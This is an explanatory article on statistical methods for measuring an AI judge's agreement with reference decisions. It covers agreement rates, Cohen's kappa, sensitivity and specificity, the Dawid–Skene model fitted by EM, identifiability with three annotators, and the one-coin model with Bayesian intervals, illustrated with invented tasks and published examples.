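# Dawid–Skene models for measuring how well an AI judge agrees with reference decisions

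## What it means to measure an AI judge against a reference

An AI judge is an AI system, now usually a large language model (LLM), that decides whether a piece of work is acceptable, such as whether an answer is correct, a chatbot's reply is safe, or a change to a program is fit to merge. Developers use AI judges because human reviewers are slow and expensive. The verdicts go into benchmark scores, safety measurements and release decisions, so developers need some idea of how good the judge is. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes the common practice, in which researchers collect human ratings of the same work, treat them as the gold standard, and count how often the judge matches them exactly or compute a correlation.

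The Dawid–Skene model is a statistical model for data in which annotators (people or machines) label the same cases and sometimes make mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed it for patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer given each true label, whereas a match count gives a single number. The need for such a model is not obvious when a trusted set of human decisions is already available. A small example shows what there is to measure.

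### Five tasks and one reviewer

In this invented example, an automated reviewer (the judge) approves or rejects items, which are individual cases such as a model's response or a code change. The items are grouped by kind into five tasks. A reference agent, which is a person, panel or system whose decisions the developers trust, also decides every item. Its decision is the reference label, which for now counts as the truth. The agreement rate is the share of items on which the judge's decision matches the reference label.

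| Task | Items | Matches | Agreement rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 176 | 0.88 | 0.83–0.92 |
| B | 120 | 96 | 0.80 | 0.72–0.86 |
| C | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.71–0.93 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.76–1.00 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.12–0.77 |

The last column gives score intervals, a standard way to show how far the rate over an unlimited supply of similar items could plausibly be from the observed rate. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends reporting the raw fraction and a confidence interval with every such percentage, and tasks D and E show why. Twelve matches out of twelve are compatible with a true rate of 0.76, and two out of five with a true rate of 0.77. Pooling all the items gives 320 of 377, or 0.85, but more than half of the items belong to task A. The plain average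 of the five rates is 0.79. Neither figure helps much in deciding whether to trust the reviewer on task E.

Task A's agreement of 0.88 would be respectable in a published evaluation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, found agreement with human experts between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. The review covers many clinical uses, so a wide spread is unsurprising. The full counts for task A make the judge look worse.

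| Task A | Reference approves | Reference rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 141 | 15 | 156 |
| Judge rejects | 9 | 35 | 44 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Prevalence is the share of items whose true label is a given class. Here the prevalence of "approve" is 150/200, or 0.75. Sensitivity is the judge's accuracy on the truly positive items, which here are those that deserve approval. It is 141/150, or 0.94. Specificity is the judge's accuracy on the truly negative items, those that deserve rejection. It is 35/50, or 0.70, so the judge approves 30% of the items it should reject. If the point of the review is to keep bad code out, this error rate matters most, but the estimate comes from only 50 items, and the 95% interval for the specificity is 0.56 to 0.81.

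The agreement rate is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence:

agreement rate = 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.88

In the agreement rate, three quarters of the weight is on the class that the reviewer judges well. A judge that approved everything without looking would have sensitivity 1, specificity 0 and an agreement rate of 0.75. The reviewer's agreement rate is only 13 percentage points higher than that.

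Two judges can also have the same agreement rate but make opposite errors. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared an LLM judge's marks on GPT-4o's answers with those of human raters. The judge and the humans agreed in 88.3% of cases, and the humans accepted 72% of the answers. Both figures are similar to those for task A, but this judge erred towards strictness. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, giving a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. It tended to reject factually consistent but underspecified answers that a human would have accepted. Replacing the task A reviewer with this judge would barely change the agreement rate but would greatly change which answers were accepted.

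The FDA makes the same point with hypothetical diagnostic tests. In two tables of 572 subjects each, overall agreement is 96.5%, but the new test finds 67.8% of the positives in one table and 97.6% in the other. The FDA therefore discourages using overall agreement on its own.

### Cohen's kappa

Researchers who distrust the raw rate usually turn to Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if judge and reference kept their own shares of approvals but handed them out independently of each other:

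kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In task A the reference approves 75% of items and the judge approves 78%. If their decisions were independent, both would approve 0.75 × 0.78 = 0.585 of the items and both would reject 0.25 × 0.22 = 0.055, so they would agree on 0.64. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than independent decisions would produce. The judge that always approves gets exactly 0, which is kappa's main advantage.

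Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who independently apply the same label to 95% of items. They will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels but had a kappa of only 0.067, because they labeled nearly everything "correct". These figures imply an expected agreement of about 92%. The same paper reports 95.7% agreement between the experts and an LLM pipeline, and takes this as a sign that the pipeline's annotations are about as good as the experts'. That inference is weak because, with labels this lopsided, a pipeline could score as well with hardly any ability to spot the rare incorrect case.

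Kappa is still a single number, though, so it doesn't show where the disagreements occur. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) used an LLM judge to check the fields of bibliography entries, and a human annotator agreed with it on 419 of 521 fields (80.4%). That rate is well below task A's, but the kappa is the same, 0.67. Much of the disagreement came from two of the nine kinds of field, and kappa rises to 0.84 without them. One was the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), where the human treated a preprint and its published version as variants of one work and the judge did not.

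*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, found an even wider spread. Three LLM judges had overall kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against a human consensus, but kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. If each criterion is a task in the sense used here, the overall kappa hides differences between tasks, as the pooled rate of 0.85 does in the invented example.

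### Matching, being right, and new items

People treat an agreement rate as the answer to at least three different questions: how often the judge matches this reference agent, how often the judge is right, and how well it will do on new items, where the mix of labels may be different.

The agreement rate is the natural measure of how often a judge matches the reference, within sampling error, provided one states what counts as a match and which run of the judge supplied the decisions, since both can change the result. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) had judge agents grade the output of coding agents from 0 to 2 on each of 11 quality dimensions. They report 93.0% "usability agreement" with the human reference scores, against 92.9% for human annotators, but this measure only distinguishes zero from nonzero grades, so a judge that gives 1 where the reference gives 2 counts as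 agreeing. They also compute exact agreement, and concede that the match between judge and humans could still be improved.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three LLM judges three times each on the same prompts. When the judges had to pick the better of two chatbot conversations, even the most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Whether such a judge agrees with the reference on a given item in a single run is therefore partly luck, even if its agreement rate over many items is fairly steady.

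Agreement with the reference doesn't establish that the judge is right, because the reference can be wrong too. FDA gives a hypothetical example with 220 subjects, a new test, an older comparison test, and a reference standard that establishes who has the condition. The two tests agree on 211 subjects, but both are wrong on 7 of them. They disagree on the other 9, and the new test is right on 8 of those. Scoring the new test against the older one would count those 8 correct results as errors. Similarly, if an AI judge had become better than its human reference, some of its correct decisions would be counted as errors, and the two-by-two table of judge against reference would not show this.

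For this reason, the FDA reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, its term for the best available method of establishing the truth. When the reference is weaker, the same calculations give what it calls positive and negative percent agreement. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) rejects kappa for choosing an LLM judge because kappa measures consistency with another labeller, while the developer wants accuracy against ground truth. That objection is fair when the labels can reasonably be treated as ground truth. The labels in *Beyond Case Law* perhaps come close, since the raters had an official answer and the relevant legal documents, and two of them rating independently reached a kappa of 0.88. If the reference is only one reviewer's opinion, the comparison measures agreement with that reviewer, even if it is reported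 as accuracy.

The question about new items depends first of all on prevalence. Suppose the reviewer keeps its sensitivity of 0.94 and its specificity of 0.70, and only the share of items that deserve approval changes:

| Share that deserves approval | Agreement rate | Score of a judge that always approves | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 (task A) | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
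| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The reviewer is the same in every row. When most items are good, its agreement rate rises to 0.93, which is still lower than approving everything would score. Kappa also changes, falling at both ends of the table, so a developer comparing kappas from two datasets could easily mistake a difference in the data for a difference in the judge.

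Collot and colleagues show how this can mislead someone choosing between judges. They compared two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% violated a safety policy. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless responses. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%. Plain accuracy is higher for the second judge, at 0.90 against 0.85, even though it misses more violations. A judge that never reported a violation would have scored higher than both, at 0.92. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of sensitivity and specificity, which does not depend on prevalence. It is higher for the first judge, at 0.81 against 0.75. For task A, balanced accuracy would be 0.82. Balanced accuracy still combines two kinds of error that may have very different consequences, and they advise looking at the confusion matrix as well.

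Sensitivity and specificity carry over to a new mix of labels only if the judge's behaviour within each class stays the same. Collot and colleagues note that LLM judges can favour the output of related models, so their error rates may depend on which model's output they are grading. Harder items within a class would also change the rates. If the reference makes errors, even the rates measured within its classes can shift with the mix of labels. When FDA quadruples the number of healthy subjects in its example without changing either test, positive percent agreement drops from 90.9% to 76.8%, because false positives make up a larger share of the older test's positive results.

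### A model for missing labels when the labels are there

The reviewer's confusion matrix for task A comes straight from the counts, without a statistical model. The reviewer approves 94% of the items that deserve approval and 30% of those that do not. Dawid and Skene addressed a harder problem. Their method estimates each annotator's error rates "even when the patient's 'true' response is not available", and it is designed largely for that situation. In the invented example, all 377 items have a reference label, so we still need to explain what the model is for.

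A Dawid–Skene model might be used to share information across tasks, so that the estimate for task E does not rest on its five items alone. It might instead be used to extend the estimates to items that the judge has decided but no reference agent has seen, or to stop treating the reference as the truth and give the reference agent its own confusion matrix.

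## The Dawid–Skene model of 1979, with true labels known and unknown

### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

Many entries in a patient record depend on judgement, and two clinicians who assess the same patient will sometimes record different answers. Dawid and Skene allowed for questions with any number of possible answers, and their example came from anaesthetics. Five anaesthetists independently read a standard form describing the health of each of 45 patients, and graded each patient from 1 to 4 on fitness for a general anaesthetic. The first anaesthetist graded the whole set three times, some weeks apart, so each patient has seven grades and the dataset has 315.

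Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, reprint the full table, which has no reference labels. All seven grades agree for only 16 of the 45 patients, and 12 of those 16 have grade 1. The first anaesthetist, rereading the same forms, gave inconsistent grades to 13 patients.

Wilson, Williams and colleagues, including Skene, reported a larger study of the same kind, with ten anaesthetists and 200 patients, in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980). They used kappa to find clusters of anaesthetists who agreed with each other, and maximum likelihood to estimate each patient's "true" category.

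### Prevalences, confusion matrices and an independence assumption

The parameters are a prevalence π(k) for each true label k and a confusion matrix for each annotator j. The matrix entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that annotator j answers l when the true label is k. Each row covers one true label and sums to 1. For a judge that approves or rejects, the "approve" row contains the sensitivity and its complement, and the "reject" row contains the specificity and its complement. With four grades, each matrix has 12 free entries, so the matrices for five anaesthetists have 60 in total. The prevalences add three more free parameters.

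The model also assumes conditional independence: once the true label is given, one annotator's errors tell nothing about another's. The probability that an item has true label k and receives the answers y₁, …, y_J from J annotators is then a plain product:

π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × … × θ_J(k, y_J)

Annotators can still agree much more often than chance under this assumption, because they respond to the same true label. The assumption rules out bad items that several reviewers tend to misjudge together. In the 1979 data, it also means treating the first anaesthetist's three gradings as separate draws from one confusion matrix, as if the anaesthetist had read the form afresh each time.

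### When every true label is known

Suppose now that a reference label gives the truth for every item. Let N(k) be the number of items with true label k, and nⱼ(k, l) the number of those to which annotator j gave the answer l. Multiplying the product above over all items and collecting equal terms gives the likelihood, the probability of the data as a function of the parameters:

[product over k of π(k)^N(k)] × [product over k and l of θ₁(k, l)^n₁(k, l)] × … × [product over k and l of θ_J(k, l)^n_J(k, l)]

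The first bracket contains only the prevalences, and each of the others contains only one annotator's confusion matrix. The maximum likelihood estimates are the parameter values that maximise the whole expression. Since no parameter appears in two brackets, we can maximise each bracket separately.

Within a bracket the rows separate too. One row contributes the sum over l of nⱼ(k, l) × log θⱼ(k, l) to the log-likelihood, and its entries must sum to 1. At the maximum, the ratio nⱼ(k, l)/θⱼ(k, l) has to be the same for every answer l, because otherwise moving a little probability from one answer to another would raise the sum. The entries are therefore proportional to the counts:

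estimate of θⱼ(k, l) = nⱼ(k, l) / (number of items with true label k that annotator j labelled)

These are row-normalised counts. For the automated reviewer on task A, they give the same sensitivity of 0.94 and specificity of 0.70 as before. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), a review of methods for misclassified medical data, gives the same formulas for comparing a fallible observer with an error-free one.

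With complete reference labels, then, the Dawid–Skene model adds nothing to a table of counts. If two more reviewers also labelled the 200 items of task A, the likelihood would gain two factors, but the judge's factor would stay the same, and so would the estimates of its confusion matrix and their standard errors. If the judge has a separate confusion matrix for each task, the matrix for task E is estimated from that task's five items, without help from the 200 items of task A. Sharing information between tasks requires an assumption that links the matrices, which the 1979 model doesn't make.

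One benefit of this simplicity is that the counts don't depend on conditional independence. If the judge and a second reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, the judge's row-normalised counts still estimate its error rates correctly.

### When no true label is known

Without the true label, the probability of an item's answers is a sum over the labels it might have:

sum over k of π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × … × θ_J(k, y_J)

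The likelihood is the product of these sums over all items. If an annotator skipped an item, the corresponding factor drops out. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, from the documentation for a statistical programming language, matches this expression to equation 2.7 of the 1979 paper. The likelihood no longer splits into one factor per annotator, because all the confusion matrices now appear inside the same sum. The other annotators' answers are now evidence about the true label, and therefore about the judge's errors.

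Dawid and Skene maximised this likelihood with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. The E-step takes the current prevalences and confusion matrices and uses Bayes' rule to compute, for each item, the probability of each possible true label.
2. The M-step recomputes the row-normalised counts, with each item split between the true labels according to those probabilities. An item with probability 0.9 of being positive counts as 0.9 of a positive item and 0.1 of a negative one.

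Majority vote is a natural starting point for the algorithm. Walter and Irwig used it on the chest X-rays of 1,692 male workers in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently recorded whether each X-ray showed pleural thickening (thickening of the lining around the lungs). The table compares the error rates from treating the majority as the truth with the maximum likelihood estimates.

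| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positives missed, majority as truth | 0.145 | 0.250 | 0.158 |
| Share of positives missed, maximum likelihood | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.251 |
| Standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate | 0.112 | 0.171 | 0.119 |
| Share of negatives called positive, majority as truth | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.013 |
| Share of negatives called positive, maximum likelihood | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.010 |

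To see what an E-step does, take a man whom only reader 1 marked positive. Majority vote puts the prevalence of thickening at 0.045. Using this and the starting error rates, the two products are:

thickening: 0.045 × 0.855 × 0.250 × 0.158 = 0.00152

no thickening: 0.955 × 0.014 × 0.963 × 0.987 = 0.01271

The probability of thickening is 0.00152/(0.00152 + 0.01271), or about 0.11. Majority vote had counted this man as healthy. There are 23 men with this pattern of answers, so they now add about 2.5 to the count of positives. After the same calculation for the other seven patterns, the expected number of positives rises from 76 to 79.7. The expected number of these that Reader 1 missed is 13.8, so the M-step raises this reader's miss rate from 0.145 to 0.174. Further rounds raise it towards the final 0.235.

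Majority vote makes the readers look more accurate than they are because it hides the misses they share. When two of the three readers miss a real case, the majority label for that man is "healthy", so their misses count as correct answers and the third reader's correct answer counts as a false alarm.

The standard errors are large for a study of 1,692 people. The model estimates that about 91 of the men had thickening. If we knew which men these were, the standard error of reader 1's miss rate would be about 0.044. It is 0.112 because the true labels are unknown, and this figure assumes that the readers' errors are independent.

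### Swapped labels and local optima

The likelihood has a symmetry, called label switching, that no amount of data can remove. In the X-ray example, we could swap the names of the two true classes, so that the prevalence becomes 0.946 instead of 0.054, and swap the rows of every reader's matrix. Each reader would then be wrong far more often than right, but the probability of the observed answers would be the same. With four classes, 24 labellings give the same likelihood.

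Choosing the right version requires information from outside the data. Swartz and colleagues propose several constraints, including that for each true label, the correct answer must be more probable than any particular wrong one. Starting from majority vote usually has much the same effect, because the estimation then begins near the version in which most annotators are right. This would fail if most annotators misread the instructions in the same way.

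EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local maximum. Dawid and Skene called it a "slow but sure" way to get the estimates, though according to Swartz and colleagues they also warned about this problem. For example, patient 36 in the anaesthetists' data received grade 3 four times and grade 4 three times, but the 1979 estimates give category 4 a probability of 1.00. When Swartz and colleagues added prior information about the error rates, they got probabilities between 0.60 and 0.98 for category 3.

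The table of grades shows how EM could end up with either answer. The first anaesthetist gave grade 4 to only two patients, numbers 11 and 36. If EM has assigned both to category 4, this anaesthetist has never given a 4 to a category 3 patient, so the estimated probability of doing so is 0 and category 3 becomes impossible for patient 36. If EM has instead assigned patient 36 to category 3, category 4 contains only patient 11, whom everybody graded 4. The estimated probability of grading a category 4 patient as 3 is then 0, so category 4 becomes impossible for patient 36. EM cannot leave either state once it has reached it.

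The data set is small for a model of this size, with only 315 grades to estimate 63 parameters. Swartz and colleagues call the maximum likelihood results "unrealistically accurate" because nearly all the estimated probabilities are 0 or 1. Dawid and Skene seem to have been aware of the problem. Walter and Irwig report that Dawid and Skene checked the stability of their results by leaving out observers and patients, and doubted whether the usual large-sample theory would apply.

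### Why two annotators are not enough

Even with unlimited data, the model can recover error rates only if the distribution of answers determines them uniquely. Walter and Irwig compare the number of parameters with the number of independent frequencies in the data. With yes/no labels and R annotators, the parameters are the prevalence and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity, which makes 2R + 1. There are 2^R possible patterns of answers, and their frequencies sum to 1, so 2^R − 1 of them are independent. Two annotators therefore give three frequencies for five parameters, while three annotators give seven frequencies for seven parameters.

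A simplified case shows what goes wrong. Assume that both labels are equally common and that annotator i is right with probability aᵢ whatever the true label. Code the two labels as +1 and −1. An annotator's answer is then the true label multiplied by +1 (if right) or −1 (if wrong), and that multiplier has an average of 2aᵢ − 1. When we multiply the answers of two annotators, the true label cancels, because its square is always 1. By conditional independence, the average of the product over many items is

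mᵢⱼ = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Suppose that this pairwise moment is 0.48 for a judge and a human reviewer, which corresponds to an agreement rate of 0.74. The judge might have accuracy 0.9 and the reviewer 0.8, since 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. But the reviewer could also be perfect and the judge right 74% of the time, or the judge perfect and the reviewer right 74% of the time. All three possibilities fit the data exactly, and having the same two annotators label more items would not help to choose between them. Treating the reviewer's decisions as reference labels means assuming that the reviewer is perfect.

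A third annotator adds two more moments. Let them be m₁₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = 0.32 and m₂₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the two moments that involve annotator 1 and dividing by the third cancels everything except annotator 1's accuracy:

(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. If we assume the annotators do better than chance, it is 0.8, so a₁ = 0.9. The other moments then give a₂ = 0.8 and a₃ = 0.7. The negative root gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which is label switching again.

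This calculation divides by m₂₃, so it fails if annotator 2 or 3 is guessing and is imprecise if either is nearly guessing. With 200 items, the standard error of m₂₃ is about 0.07. If the observed value were 0.17 instead of 0.24, with the other two moments unchanged, the estimate of a₁ would be 0.98, and at 0.31 it would be 0.85. With 200 reference labels, the standard error of a₁ would be about 0.02.

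The full binary model, with unequal prevalence and separate sensitivities and specificities, works in a similar way. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the identities. Code the answers as 0 and 1, write π for the prevalence of the positive class, and let gⱼ be annotator j's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for an annotator whose answers are unrelated to the truth. Then

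covariance of annotators i and j = π(1 − π) gᵢ gⱼ

third central moment = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) g₁ g₂ g₃

where the third central moment is the average product of all three annotators' deviations from their own means. If we square it and divide by the product of the three covariances, the g's cancel and what remains is (1 − 2π)²/(π(1 − π)). For the X-ray data this ratio is about 15.4, which gives a prevalence of 0.054 or 0.946. If the readers are better than chance, the positive third moment picks out 0.054, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate. The covariances then give the three g's, and each reader's overall share of positive answers separates the two error rates.

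Three annotators remain the minimum with more than two classes. For four classes, Walter and Irwig count 27 parameters against 15 frequencies with two annotators, and 39 against 63 with three. Having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and the 1979 paper didn't provide such a guarantee. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that nobody at the time understood when the algorithm converges or when the data determine the parameters. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reports a later result that three annotators are enough to determine the parameters, up to relabelling the classes, if they label enough items in common and their confusion matrices are non-singular, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. An annotator who cannot tell two classes apart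 has two identical rows and fails this condition.

Two annotators can also be enough. Walter and Irwig describe a design in which both annotators label two populations with different prevalences. If each annotator's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six frequencies for six unknowns. A developer could try this with a judge and a fallible reviewer on two tasks, but each would need to have the same error rates on both tasks, which is a strong assumption when the tasks are different kinds of work.

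### When some labels are known

Developers who check an AI judge usually have a calibration set, in which each item has both the judge's decision and a reference label, and a larger set of items with only the judge's decision. In the likelihood for such data, each labelled item contributes the product for its known label, and each unlabelled item contributes the sum of these products over the possible labels. EM changes only in the E-step, where each labelled item keeps probability 1 on its reference label and only the unlabelled items get probabilities from Bayes' rule. The M-step then adds whole counts from the labelled items to fractional counts from the unlabelled ones.

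*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* (Carpenter, 2011) extended the model in this way for crowd workers who judged whether documents were relevant to a search query. Known labels also resolve label switching, because they fix which class is which.

Sometimes the unlabelled items correct an error that the calibration set alone would produce. Suppose that on task A the reference agent had reviewed all 44 of the judge's rejections, but only 52 of its 156 approvals, chosen at random. In a typical sample, 47 of those 52 would be right and 5 wrong. The labelled items alone would then give a sensitivity of 47/56, or 0.84, and a specificity of 35/40, or 0.88. Both are far from the 0.94 and 0.70 in the full data, because the reference agent reviewed a smaller share of the approvals than of the rejections.

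The partly labelled likelihood includes the other 104 approvals. At its maximum, each has probability 47/52 of being correct, so they add 94 correct approvals and 10 wrong ones. The totals are then 141 and 15, as in the original table, and the estimates return to 0.94 and 0.70.

The result is less reassuring when the unlabelled items come from a different source. Suppose that all 200 items of task A have reference labels, and that the judge then approves 600 of 1,000 new items, so its approval rate falls from 78% to 60%. If the model uses a single prevalence and a single confusion matrix for old and new items, it has to fit one approval rate, 63%, to both groups. The estimated sensitivity then moves from 0.94 to 0.88 and the specificity from 0.70 to 0.83. The model fits badly, because the drop in approval rate is much too large to be chance. If the new items have their own prevalence, the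 model reproduces both approval rates exactly, and the sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.94 and 0.70. The model's estimate is then that only 47% of the new items deserve approval.

The judge's decisions cannot confirm that conclusion, though, because the judge may have become stricter instead. If 75% of the new items still deserve approval, a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.85 on those items would also produce an approval rate of 60%. If the items got worse, 73% of the new approvals are correct, compared with 94% if the judge got stricter. Reference labels for 50 of those approvals, chosen at random, would probably be enough to tell which happened, since about 37 would be correct in the first case and 47 in the second. More annotators on the new items could also help, because their answers now provide evidence about the unknown labels, but only to the extent that their errors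 are independent of the judge's.

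## The one-coin model: a single accuracy for each annotator

### From a matrix to one number

Even with only five anaesthetists to model, Dawid and Skene had just 315 grades from which to estimate 63 parameters. Crowdsourcing, in which researchers pay large numbers of people over the internet to label data, made this shortage worse. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) used a dataset in which 177 workers gave 15,567 judgements of web search results in five classes, an average of 88 labels per worker. A five-class confusion matrix has 20 free entries, so there are about four labels for each entry. Some workers have even fewer, because the labels are spread unevenly among them. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, warn that the full matrix often overfits small datasets, meaning that it fits chance patterns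 in the sample as well as the workers' real habits.

They describe two ways of restricting the matrix. The milder one keeps a separate accuracy for each true label but spreads the errors evenly over the wrong answers, which leaves K parameters for K classes. The stricter one also makes the accuracy the same for every true label, which leaves one parameter. For the search results, the milder restriction reduces each worker's parameters from 20 to 5, and the stricter one reduces them to 1. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the milder restriction changes nothing.

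The stricter version is the one-coin model. An annotator with accuracy a who faces an item with true label k gives each answer l with probability

a, if l = k

(1 − a)/(K − 1), if l is any of the K − 1 wrong labels

With five classes and an accuracy of 0.8, each of the four wrong labels has probability 0.05. Annotators' errors are still assumed to be independent given the true label.

The coins seem to come from Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2009), who worked on detecting cancer in medical images. In their model, described in *Supervised Learning from Multiple Experts*, each annotator has two biased coins, one for positive items and one for negative items. The annotator flips the coin for the item's true class and reports the true label on heads and the wrong one on tails. The probability of heads is the annotator's sensitivity for the positive coin and specificity for the negative coin. If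 the two probabilities are equal, one coin is enough, which is how Gao and Zhou (2013) explain the name "one-coin" in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*.

*Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) attributes the one-coin simplification to work by Karger and colleagues, by Dalvi and colleagues, and by Ghosh, Kale and McAfee. The last of these, *Who moderates the moderators?* (2011), studied how a website could use viewers' ratings to find abusive posts when some viewers are unreliable. Theorists also liked the model because they could prove results about it. *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) adopts it to study the basic properties of crowdsourcing without the complications of richer models.

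This makes the terminology confusing. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014), for example, uses "Dawid-Skene model" for the binary one-coin version, although the 1979 paper gave every annotator a full confusion matrix. When a team reports that it "fitted Dawid–Skene" to an AI judge, readers should check how many parameters the judge had.

### Fitting it without true labels

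When the true labels are missing, the EM algorithm works as before, except that the M-step has only one number to update for each annotator. Toloka's *OneCoinDawidSkene*, a routine in a Python library for crowdsourced labels, differs from the library's full Dawid–Skene routine only in this step. Let qᵢ(l) be the current probability that item i has true label l. The new accuracy of an annotator who labelled n items is the expected share of correct answers:

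a = (1/n) × [sum over those items of qᵢ(the annotator's answer)]

The three-annotator calculation in the previous section, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, was a one-coin model. It used only the rates at which pairs of annotators agree, whereas estimating the full matrix requires statistics on three annotators at once. Zhang and colleagues extend the calculation to K classes by measuring each accuracy relative to 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing, instead of one half. They also prove that the one-coin model needs far fewer items than the full model, and that the error in an estimated accuracy does not depend on how rare any class is. In the full model, each row of the matrix is estimated only from items of its own class, so the row for a rare class is estimated poorly. The one-coin model avoids this by assuming that each annotator is as accurate on rare classes as on common ones.

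### With known labels, a binomial proportion

Now let the reference label give the truth for all n items, and let c be the number on which the judge matches it. Each match contributes a factor a to the likelihood, and each mismatch contributes (1 − a)/(K − 1). Apart from a constant, the likelihood is

a^c × (1 − a)^(n − c)

This is the binomial likelihood, the same as for the bias of a coin that has come up heads c times in n flips. The number of classes affects only the constant. To find the maximum, set the derivative of the logarithm to zero:

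c/a = (n − c)/(1 − a), which gives a = c/n

With complete reference labels, the maximum likelihood estimate of a single judge's accuracy on a single task is exactly the agreement rate, so it can be found by counting matches without fitting a one-coin model. The model also gives a standard error, √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 0.023 for task A.

Gao and Zhou show that, under some conditions, the same standard error applies even without any true labels. Their result assumes that the number of workers grows, that there are many more items than workers, and that the workers are jointly accurate enough to reveal nearly every true label. Once the labels are practically known, we can again estimate a worker's accuracy by counting correct answers. Three annotators are too few to reveal the labels this well, so the standard errors in the previous section were much larger.

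The estimate c/n has an obvious weakness on task D, where 12 matches out of 12 give an accuracy of 1.00 and a standard error of 0. A Bayesian analysis avoids this by starting from a prior distribution for a. If the prior is uniform, so that all accuracies from 0 to 1 are equally plausible beforehand, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood above. That makes it a Beta distribution:

a, given the data, follows Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1)

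The posterior mean is (c + 1)/(n + 2), as if the judge had one extra match and one extra mismatch. The posterior's peak is still at c/n. The table gives the results for the invented reviewer, with an interval from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of the posterior.

| Task | Matches | Agreement rate | Posterior mean | 95% posterior interval | Probability that accuracy exceeds 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
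| A | 176 of 200 | 0.88 | 0.876 | 0.83–0.92 | over 0.99 |
| B | 96 of 120 | 0.80 | 0.795 | 0.72–0.86 | 0.46 |
| C | 34 of 40 | 0.85 | 0.833 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.74 |
| D | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.929 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.95 |
| E | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.429 | 0.12–0.78 | 0.02 |

The Wilson (score) intervals given earlier for these tasks are almost the same, with the largest differences, about 0.01, on tasks D and E. A Wilson interval contains every accuracy for which the observed count would be within 1.96 standard errors of its expected value. Its centre is (c + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), so it also pulls the estimate towards one half, slightly more than the posterior mean does. The textbook interval, c/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has no such adjustment. It runs from −0.03 to 0.83 on task E and has zero width on task D.

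The two methods agree so closely that it matters little which one is used to report an interval. The posterior is more convenient for decisions, because a developer who requires an accuracy of at least 0.80 can read the probability of meeting that requirement from the last column. This probability is higher for task C than for task B, even though task C has a third as many items.

On the small tasks, these probabilities depend heavily on the prior. Liu, Peng and Ihler, in *Variational Inference for Crowdsourcing*, recommend a Beta(2, 1) prior for crowd workers, which favours higher accuracies and has a mean of 2/3. This prior would raise the posterior mean on task E from 0.43 to 0.50 but change the mean on task A by less than 0.001. Neither prior uses information about this particular reviewer. The other four tasks are a better source of information about task E, and hierarchical models build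 a prior from them.

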